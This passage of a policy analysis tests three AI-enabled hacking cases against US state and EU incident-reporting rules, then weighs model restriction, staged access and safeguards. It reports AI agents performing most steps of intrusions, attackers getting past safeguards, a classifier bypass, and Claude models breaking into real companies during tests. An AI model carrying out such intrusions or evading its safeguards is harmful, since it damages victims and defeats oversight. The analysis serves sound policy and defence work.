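GTG-1002's campaign took place in September 2025, before any of the state laws was in force, so applying them to that case is hypothetical. SB 53 applied to most of the Mexican breach, which ran from late December to mid-February, and to the novice's use of a stolen copy of Claude Code from February. Applying the New York and Illinois laws is hypothetical in all three cases. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they used in training, so outsiders can only guess which models passed 10^26 operations. The rest of the test assumes that the models in these cases did.

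No public account of the three cases reports a death or injury, so only the $1 billion property threshold could apply. SB 53 covers intangible property, so data may qualify, but the law doesn't specify whether an owner has "lost" data that a thief copied if the owner still has it. If copying doesn't count, none of the three cases comes close to the threshold, based on what is publicly known.

If copying does count, whether the thefts in Mexico pass $1 billion depends on what a record is worth. The five largest sets of citizens' records total about 436 million, so they would pass $1 billion at about $2.30 a record. If a court instead treated each of the nine agencies as a separate incident, the tax authority's 247 million records would have to be worth just over $4 each. Neither figure is absurd, but nobody has established the actual value.

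GTG-1002 got into major technology companies, whose secrets could be very valuable, but Anthropic has not said what the group took. To reach the total, the novice's 14 victims would have had to lose an average of $71 million, and there is no confirmation that he made any money. A fall in a victim's share price would not count toward the total, because New York's law excludes lost equity value and an analysis by the California State Assembly lists a similar exemption.

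### Human oversight

GTG-1002 fails this part of the test because the definition requires the absence of oversight, intervention and supervision, and its operators did some of each. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, although one could argue that ten minutes of review after hours of work by an agent isn't "meaningful".

The Mexican case is even clearer, because the attacker gave about one instruction for every five commands. The novice's case comes closest to meeting the definition. He left most of the steps to Claude and probably could not have judged many of them. But he started the sessions, set the goals and could have stopped the agent at any time. The laws leave open whether somebody who doesn't understand an attack can meaningfully supervise it.

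The case that best fits the autonomy requirement is the one with the least known harm. The requirement also excludes attacks in which a person directs every step, even though an attacker who supervises an agent carefully may do more damage than one who leaves it alone. A regulator would probably want to know about such attacks, which include serious compromises described in Anthropic's September report.

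### The model's role and the developer's knowledge

Claude's contribution to all three operations was material on any ordinary reading of the word. The laws exclude harm from a model combined with other software only if the model's contribution was not material, so GTG-1002's use of common hacking tools would not have exempted Anthropic. The definition does not depend on what would have happened without the model, though a sceptic who thinks ordinary scripts could have done the same work might still dispute that Claude's contribution was material.

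OpenAI's position in the Mexican case is different because GPT-4.1 only advised the attacker. It would be hard to say that the model engaged in a cyberattack under the state definitions, but the European code also covers indirect involvement.

Developers have no duty to report a qualifying incident until they know about it. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing the operation. California's 15-day deadline, counted from the first alert, would have fallen after the investigation ended. A 72-hour deadline could have fallen during it, depending on when Anthropic had enough evidence to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. Anthropic told the authorities during those ten days, so a legal duty would mainly have required it to notify a state office as well.

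Anthropic knew about the Mexican theft by late February at the latest, when it responded to Gambit's findings. The theft had ended by then. No account shows that either developer knew about the novice before OALABS published its research in June. Their safeguards had blocked him ten times, but it is debatable whether a company "discovers" something that its software recorded and no employee read. The wording in New York and Illinois, which refers to a developer "learning facts", raises the same question.

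The European code deals better with incidents that developers miss. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign it must look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give outsiders a way to report them. A developer that follows the code should find a case like Gambit's or OALABS's soon after it is published. The states accept reports from the public, so Gambit could have reported its case to California directly. But SB 53 sets no deadline for a developer to find an incident it has missed.

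### The results

| | GTG-1002 | Mexican breach | Novice's 14 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| More than $1 billion in property | Unknown; depends on the value of any secrets taken | Depends on whether copied records count as lost, and at what price | Very unlikely |
| No meaningful human oversight | Not met | Not met | Open to argument |
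| Material contribution by the model | Met | Met for Claude, arguable for GPT-4.1 | Met |
| Developer's knowledge | Mid-September 2025 | By late February 2026 | Not shown before June 2026 |
| Reportable under the state definitions | No | No | Almost certainly not |
| Reportable under the EU code | Probably, if a cyberattack alone is enough | Same, with doubt about victims outside the EU | Same, if the break-ins were "serious" |

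The European answers come with further caveats. The rules applied to new models from 2 August 2025, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, so whether they covered GTG-1002 depends partly on which version of Claude the group used. The Act covers models sold in the EU, but it is less clear that a provider has to report a theft from the Mexican tax authority to the Commission. The case for a duty to report would be much stronger if the victim were in the EU, particularly if the intruder took personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right there. Until August 2026, the Commission also could not fine anyone for failing to report.

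### Why a lower threshold is hard to set

California's legislators listed "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among their concerns in SB 53's opening findings. But the definition they adopted does not cover the hacking described here, because it applies the threshold to each incident separately. Suppose, hypothetically, that criminals used the same model for 400 thefts of $3 million each. The total would be $1.2 billion, but each theft would be only 0.3 percent of the $1 billion threshold, so no developer would have to report any of them. A single break-in at a software supplier with thousands of customers might count as one incident and reach the threshold more easily, even if the harm to each victim was the same.

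Legislators considered wider definitions. An earlier text of the RAISE Act on the New York State Senate's website covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if the harm had not happened. According to the National Law Review, the qualifying events included critical failures of a developer's controls and unauthorised use of a frontier model. The novice's use of a stolen copy of Claude Code was unauthorised, so his case could have qualified if it also showed the increased risk. New York has since replaced that list with California's. Before passing SB 53, California had narrowed some of its categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

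There is a reasonable argument for narrowing the set of incidents that developers must report. Reporting each of the 832 bans in Anthropic's June study would have meant 16 reports a week from one developer. Most of those users were preparing attacks, and an emergency office could do very little with a report that someone had asked for help disguising malware. Officials who receive hundreds of such reports may also take longer to notice a serious one. A 72-hour deadline adds to the problem because developers will file early to be safe and correct the details later.

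The law could instead require individual reports only for accounts that used AI to move through a network. Only 54 of the 832 accounts did so, or about one a week, which is a manageable number. It would be smaller still if developers had to report only intrusions with a confirmed victim. They could report the remaining bans as quarterly totals. A rule like this would have covered GTG-1002 and, once outsiders had published their findings, the other two cases. It would also need to require developers to look for incidents, because a duty to report only known incidents would otherwise reward companies for not investigating.

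### What breached organisations already have to report

Organisations that suffer a break-in face much lower reporting thresholds than the developers whose models helped the attacker. The EU's data protection law, as adopted in 2016, gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that European financial firms must also report major technology incidents under a separate law. In the United States, a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule gives listed companies four business days to disclose an incident once they decide it is material to investors.

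These duties don't depend on whether the intruder used AI. If GTG-1002 had stolen customers' data from a European bank, the bank would have had to report the theft, even though no American state would have required Anthropic to report it. The bank's report would describe the loss but probably not mention Claude, since a victim can rarely tell which model an intruder used.

Victims also can't report intrusions they haven't noticed. Sometimes only the developer knows, as with the organisations that Claude broke into during tests. The reporting sections of the three state laws require the developer to tell officials but don't require it to tell the victim. A duty to warn identified victims would help more people than a faster report to a state office, and it would not need a billion-dollar threshold.

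### Federal proposals

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act a week later (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). The order does not cancel any state law by itself. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says a challenge would need further action by an agency or a court, and advises companies to assume that the state requirements still apply.

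Congress has been slow to offer a replacement. When Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation (quoted in the Daily Herald). At the end of November, Amodei was still asking for a federal law that would let the government halt dangerous models.

Each of these state laws lets developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's own reporting requirements if the federal standard is at least as strict, though the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires independent audits. A federal rule that copied the states' definitions would have changed nothing in the three intrusions. A rule with a threshold like the European code's could have led both Anthropic and OpenAI to report the Mexican breach to the same agency, which could then have connected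 the two halves of the operation. Those reports would still have come too late to stop the theft unless one of the companies had noticed the attacker sooner.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would put the most advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before release. Testing might have warned officials that Claude could help an intruder, but it probably wouldn't have kept the models in these cases off the market. Claude Opus 4.6, which was newer than the models that GTG-1002 and the novice used, never completed the British institute's simulated takeover of a company network. A tester who reserved the highest concern for models that could complete it would have passed the earlier models.

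Licensing, or a power to block releases, would go further. The government improvised such a power in June 2026 with its export controls on Claude Fable 5. If officials had formally held that power in November 2025, they could have suspended Claude after reading about GTG-1002, a month before the Mexican breach began. The attacker in that breach would have lost the agent that ran most of the remote commands, but every honest user would have lost Claude too. The attacker was also using an OpenAI model and might have looked for another agent.

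## Whether a misuse incident should change a release plan

If American officials had held the power to suspend Claude in November 2025, they would have had to decide whether one espionage campaign was a good enough reason to use it. The argument for restricting a model because attackers have misused it, or probably will, needs four premises:

1. The model gives attackers real uplift.
2. They could not get the same help elsewhere.
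3. Restriction costs attackers more than it costs defenders.
4. Cheaper safeguards would not do as well.

All four have to be true. For example, a model might help criminals a great deal, but withholding it would achieve little if they could download an equally good one.

### What an incident is evidence of

An incident can be evidence of what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, or how much attackers want to use it, but few incidents are good evidence of all three.

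| Incident | Capability | Safeguards | Attackers' demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign, 2025 | The model could carry out most steps of an intrusion | Operators got past them for up to two weeks | A well-resourced group chose a hosted American model |
| Claude's break-ins during tests, 2026 | Models could get into real companies | No evidence | No evidence |
| Amazon's bypass of Claude Fable 5 | Nothing that weaker models lacked, according to Anthropic | One gap | No evidence |
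| A criminal's search for an unreleased Claude model | No evidence | Access controls held | At least one group wanted it badly |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models involved in the break-ins during tests ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on released models, as is standard in such tests. The break-ins are therefore not evidence that a customer could have got Claude to do the same thing.

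A developer can usually learn more about a model's capabilities from tests than from a misuse incident. The British AI Security Institute could run the same simulated attack ten times and count the steps, but the Chinese campaign happened once, with human help that nobody has measured. So an incident should change a developer's view of its safeguards, or of demand from attackers, more often than its view of the model's abilities. If a safeguard failed, the developer should repair it, and withhold the model only if the repair doesn't work or takes too long.

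### Whether the uplift was real

The novice in the OALABS case is the best evidence of real uplift. He gave vague directions, Claude worked out the steps, and he broke into at least 14 companies, which he probably could not have done alone. The Chinese group and the attacker in Mexico clearly saved labour, but both had skills of their own.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, object that people credit models with abilities that come from the software around them. They built a flaw-finding program around a very small model, and it found all nine flaws they had planted in a test target. When they removed the components they had written by hand, the same model could not crash the target through any of the nine flaws, and it cited the right line of code for only two. They also mention a public ranking in which one model's pass rate ranged from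 about 20 to 80 percent depending on the software around it.

Some of the uplift in the Chinese campaign must therefore have come from the people who built its framework. But planted flaws are a much easier target than a company's network, and a good scaffold can't always make up for a weaker model. On the simulated network, Claude Opus 4.6 never completed the takeover that Mythos Preview completed in three of ten attempts.

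Riegler and colleagues conclude that restricting a model is necessary but not enough, and that whoever builds the scaffold should have a duty to assess what the whole system can do. Attackers would ignore that duty, but a regulator could apply it to the makers of the ready-made hacking frameworks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre partly blames for the recent rise in attacks.

Agents also fail often, but this doesn't necessarily make the uplift small. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criminal who attacks thousands of targets can tolerate failing at most of them. As a hypothetical example, if an agent costs $2 per target and gets into one target in a hundred, each break-in costs $200 on average.

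### Whether attackers had an alternative

Anthropic's September report measures uplift against having no AI. That comparison overstates what any single release adds, because attackers may have access to another model.

The June export controls are the clearest test, because a government restricted a model and its developer then checked what weaker models could do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government never explained its reasoning. But if the tests were fair, attackers had plenty of alternatives to the one model officials suspended.

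That result concerns one bypass. In April, no model on public sale could match Mythos Preview on the simulated network, so attackers had no equal alternative. By the autumn, they could download GLM-5.3, which Lambert judged to be about as good. Attackers may therefore have no alternative to a model when it is new but have one six months later.

Some attackers can replace a withheld model more easily than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this by assuming that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant average rate, λ, per year. The chance that a group still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt), which is also the share of the model's usefulness that immediate release would add for the group by then. The baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After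 one year, immediate release would add 39 percent of the model's usefulness for the adversaries, 50 percent for the defenders, and nearly all of it for opportunists with almost no other route.

These rates are assumed, not measured, but the pattern is plausible. Withholding a model should hinder people like the novice much more than a state agency, which can steal, copy or build a substitute. But even the novice had another way to get a model, because he was using a stolen copy of Claude Code.

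Commey adds that a substitute has to be adequate for the task. A model that finds flaws well may still be poor at running a whole intrusion, and AISI's measurements of open-weight models are consistent with this.

### Who loses more from restriction

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence on the defenders' side. It compares the large American firms in Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to those firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed after the launch and took no longer to fix reported flaws.

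Mosk also found that the share of the firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 percent. This happened because the firms disclosed more flaws while the number exploited stayed the same. If a firm used to disclose 1,000 flaws and now discloses 2,500, and attackers exploit 14 in both cases, the share falls from 1.4 to 0.56 percent, but its customers face as many exploited flaws as before. The result does answer the worry that publishing so many flaws would give attackers more to work with. Mosk has no data on whether customers installed the fixes.

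Independent researchers, who had no access to the model, were also affected. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They shifted their work instead of leaving the market, which probably helped the companies that Anthropic had left out.

But Mosk's results show the benefit of giving some defenders the model, not the benefit of denying it to everyone else. Nobody has measured how many intrusions attackers would have carried out with Mythos Preview between April and June. And if access helped the Glasswing firms this much, the lack of it left other firms less secure than they could have been.

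Defenders can't keep the benefits of an openly sold model to themselves. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) lists defensive abilities that also help attackers. For example, a model that finds flaws for a team writing patches will also find them for an intruder. Happe and colleagues expect the net effect to favour attackers in the short term, even if defenders gain in the long run.

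Restricting a model also creates risks for the defenders who get access to it. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the advantage goes to those who can obtain, afford and operate the most capable systems, but they can lose that access. In June, Glasswing's partners lost access to Mythos 5 overnight because of a dispute about Fable 5.

### Saxe's case for wide release with monitoring

Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that developers should make models with the strongest security abilities widely available on their own servers, monitor them for abuse and respond quickly. He points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation they choose, so defenders have more to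 gain from a better tool and a strong reason to adopt it quickly.

Saxe also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on hosted models, because dedicated teams will watch and block them there. The known cases seem to conflict with this, since attackers used Claude Code in the Mexican, OALABS and CyberXero campaigns. Attackers who run open models leave less evidence, so Saxe may still be right that most will move to those models. However, his plan depends on developers catching the attackers who stay on hosted models, and outsiders exposed all three of those campaigns.

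His point about skill also applies mainly to expert teams. An expert who could already break in gains some speed, but a novice may gain the ability to break in.

Saxe wrote on 1 July that "the sky is not falling" and that AI had mostly improved existing tactics. He wants defenders to use AI to fix the weaknesses that let attackers into most networks, such as exposed administration pages, missing multi-factor authentication and outdated software. Four months after he wrote, Britain reported in a post that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly. It also found that good basic security would have prevented nearly all of them, which supports his remedy.

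He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would help some attackers, but thinks it more dangerous for Western companies to let models that China controls run commands on their servers. He argues that monitoring makes the wide release of hosted models tolerable, but nobody can monitor a downloaded copy, so the two positions are hard to reconcile.

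### The case for established controls

Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that several security specialists think familiar methods can largely contain the danger. Matt Hartman, a former official at the American cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends monitoring what agents do, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour. Amodei had warned that a swarm of agents might take over the entire internet within a year. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how the agents would keep control of the machines or escape law enforcement.

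These specialists were mostly discussing agents that overstep by themselves. Permissions work well against that because the agent's owner wants them to work. An attacker can grant his own agent any permission, which leaves only the victim's controls. Such controls kept the intruder away from the physical equipment at the Monterrey water utility, but they won't help an organisation that lacks the money or staff to put them in place, as many victims in the other cases did.

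A developer can also restrict one ability and release the rest of the model. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) recommends controlling specific high-risk capabilities rather than entire models. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 by diverting hacking requests to an older model, but it also wrongly diverted a good deal of other work. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimates that about 5 percent of an ordinary user's queries triggered the safeguards. He still thinks users were better off, since the realistic alternative was using the older model for every query.

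If Fable 5's classifiers work as well as the tests suggest, less restrictive safeguards could replace withholding a model by June, although Anthropic believed in April that they could not. The difference after those nine weeks was the quality of the safeguards, and a good release plan would state in advance what quality it requires.

### A worked estimate

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose attackers attempt 100 intrusions with a new model in its first year, and 70 of them would happen anyway, with another model or with none. Safeguards stop half of the other 30, so releasing the model adds 15 intrusions. If defenders also use the model to prevent 25 intrusions that would otherwise have happened, the release reduces the total number of intrusions by ten.

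If only 20 of the 100 would happen anyway, the verdict turns.

| | Good alternatives | Few alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted with the model | 100 | 100 |
| Would happen anyway | 70 | 20 |
| Depend on the model | 30 | 80 |
| Of those, safeguards stop | 15 | 40 |
| Added by release | 15 | 40 |
| Prevented by defenders | 25 | 25 |
| Net effect of release | 10 fewer | 15 more |

Better safeguards could reverse this result. If attackers have few alternatives to the model, the safeguards would have to stop 55 of the 80 intrusions that depend on it, or 69 percent, for release to break even.

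A developer can't tell from an incident report which column it is in. Suppose the safeguards also stop half of the attempts that would happen anyway, and the attackers they stop then succeed with another tool. In both columns, 50 intrusions get past the safeguards and use the model. Release caused 15 of them in the left-hand column and 40 in the right-hand column. So the chance that release caused the intrusion in a given report is 30 percent in the left-hand column and 80 percent in the right-hand column, even if the report is identical.

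The example also assumes that all intrusions do equal harm. When attackers have good alternatives, 35 of the intrusions that would happen anyway use the new model, which may make them more damaging. If each did 30 percent more damage, the extra harm would equal that of about ten more intrusions and cancel out the benefit of release.

Real estimates are harder still. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) lists a release's likely effect on total cyber risk among the things that a decision maker would want to know but its models cannot easily provide. For example, a criminal who sells access to a network can set off many kinds of harm later. The models also assume that attackers can use the AI's abilities freely, so they leave out the safeguards that stopped half the attempts in the example above. Commey's fuller model compares four policies, from controlled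 access to minimally restricted open weights, and finds each one best for some input values.

### Staged and differential access

A model may start in the right-hand column and move to the left as alternatives catch up, which is a reason to release it in stages.

The idea of restricting access to AI models is older than the present cases. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces it through the work of Solaiman, who described a gradient of release from fully closed to fully open, and Shevlane, who proposed giving people access through an interface that lets the developer monitor use and revoke access. Seger and colleagues later advised against unrestricted release of the most capable models. The MAIAM scheme itself would sort users by purpose and put regulators in charge of the tiers.

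*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes "differential access", which means shaping who gets an AI system's hacking abilities so that defenders gain an advantage. Developers would promote low-risk abilities widely, manage access to riskier ones, and restrict the most dangerous to a few selected defenders. The report insists that some defenders should have access even at the strictest level, because otherwise attackers who obtain similar tools elsewhere will face organisations that have had no chance to prepare. It calls this danger an "offensive overhang".

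One of its suggestions would help organisations that could never qualify for an account. A government or developer would keep a powerful model to itself and use it to test other organisations' systems for them. A town's water company could then learn what a strong attacker would find without running the model, although it would still need someone to fix the problems.

A head start helps only if the chosen defenders use the model to put working protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before public release. In Commey's model, the probability of this is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)), where μ is the yearly rate at which defenders deploy that protection, λ is the yearly rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders need three months on average, which is an invented figure, μ is 4. With Commey's baseline rate for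 adversaries, a six-month head start then succeeds 74 percent of the time and a three-month one 57 percent. The open-source maintainers with thousands of unpatched flaws still lacked working protection after five months.

Zhuo and colleagues propose confining the strongest offensive agents to audited practice networks and using what they learn there to train agents that can only defend. They doubt that access controls will last, because models leak and other people build their own. That is a good reason not to count on a long head start, though a short one would still have some value.

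### Three readings of a clean record

Anthropic reported in September that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. Readers could take this as proof that the danger was exaggerated or that restriction works, depending on whether they oppose or favour restriction.

Neither has much evidence to draw on. Anthropic had vetted the roughly 200 organisations that had Mythos before Fable 5 came out, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. The public had Fable 5 for three days in June and then from 1 July, so the report covers at most about nine weeks of general use. It describes only six groups that carried out intrusions, and some had finished before June. Even if each of the six had an independent one in four chance of using these models, there would be an 18 percent chance that none did.

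Anthropic's explanation is that its safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful work. If that is right, its records should contain many blocked attempts by people it later banned, and it could publish how many. It would also have to explain how it counts diverted requests, because an attacker who tried Fable 5 and got Opus 4.8 instead might be recorded as an Opus user.

Attackers may not have needed the stronger models, in which case there would be few blocked attempts. The groups in the September report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models to break into many organisations and find previously unknown flaws, and Fable 5 costs more than Opus. But there was some demand, since one group tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model. Demand would probably grow if defenders fixed the old weaknesses that make weaker models good enough.

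Or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Its first search of its own test records, in July, found three break-ins but missed a fourth, from January. Staff discovered that one in August only because they were gathering transcripts for METR, an outside research group, and noticed some that the search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further incident as serious. Customers' traffic should be harder to search, since attackers try to hide. An attacker's abandoned logs could settle the matter if they showed successful use of Fable 5.

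The three readings point to different policies. If the safeguards limited misuse, a developer can sell such a model widely as long as it keeps them. If attackers didn't need the model, loosening the safeguards would do little harm for now, though this could change quickly. If detection failed, the developer should improve its monitoring before it loosens any safeguards. The September finding doesn't favour any of these readings enough to justify changing a release plan.

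### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

Waiting for an incident also means that the first lesson may come only after severe harm. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out what would have led to it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper and colleagues published at Harvard in October 2026, does this for an attack using cyber, biological or chemical means. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute, and ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

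In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper said the paper's thresholds for a major event come from AI laws: more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. He expects the first such attack to involve either a hosted model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model. The paper concludes that the outcome depends largely on choices companies and governments are making now.

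That prediction is broad, since it excludes only hosted models with good safeguards. If Casper is right, a developer that keeps strong safeguards on a hosted model is unlikely to be the source of the first disaster, and restricting that model further would protect people less than improving the safeguards on the worst-protected models.

No known intrusion with a coding agent has come close to these thresholds, so a sceptic could say that the exercise assumes what is in dispute. But the authors only need to show that an attack is likely enough to prepare for. Casper also hopes the paper will lead to a better-informed discussion after any attack. Officials improvised the June suspension within days, which is a reason to decide beforehand what evidence would justify a suspension.

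### Matching the response to the evidence

The more people a response affects, the more evidence it needs.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban accounts and warn victims | Signs that a particular account is attacking someone | The Chinese espionage campaign |
| Repair a safeguard | A bypass that other people could repeat | Anthropic's new classifier in June |
| Block one ability, or reserve it for verified users | Tests showing that it adds to what attackers already have, and a classifier that can recognise it | Claude Fable 5 |
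| Release only to chosen organisations | The same test results, no adequate classifier, and defenders who can use the time | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Suspend a model already on sale | Serious harm that is happening or close, and that a repair would come too late to stop | The June export controls, on disputed evidence |
| Cancel a model | Signs that even its developer cannot rely on it | GPT-6.1 Astra |

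A single intrusion can justify bans and repairs, but justifying wider restrictions also requires tests of what the model adds, because one case doesn't show what the attacker would have done without the model.

After the June suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to judge how serious a bypass is. The scale is based on how much more the bypass lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. According to Riegler and colleagues, a bypass scores zero on the draft scale if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time. If Anthropic's account of the evidence is right, Amazon's bypass would score at or near zero.

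Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. So a repair was possible within about two weeks, and a less drastic response might have been enough. Officials could fairly answer that Anthropic might have worked more slowly if its models had still been on sale. Officials also had no agreed scale to consult at the time. If developers write one themselves, it will need outside scrutiny before governments rely on it.

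Happe and colleagues recall that in 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms exports, added software for breaking into computers to its control list. The wording hindered ordinary security work, such as sharing details of flaws across borders. After protests from researchers and companies, the United States declined to adopt the rule as written, and the rule's scope was later narrowed to allow harmless security work. Happe and colleagues' test for withholding a tool is whether it lowers the barrier to misuse significantly more than it helps defence. That is the right comparison, but a developer still has to estimate both effects.

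Developers of open-weight models need the evidence earlier, because they can't recall weights that people have downloaded. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* therefore recommends opening models only when there is credible evidence that their risks can be mitigated, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that government bodies have recognised limits on publishing the strongest models' weights as one of the most powerful safeguards available, but that there is no clear mechanism for implementing them.
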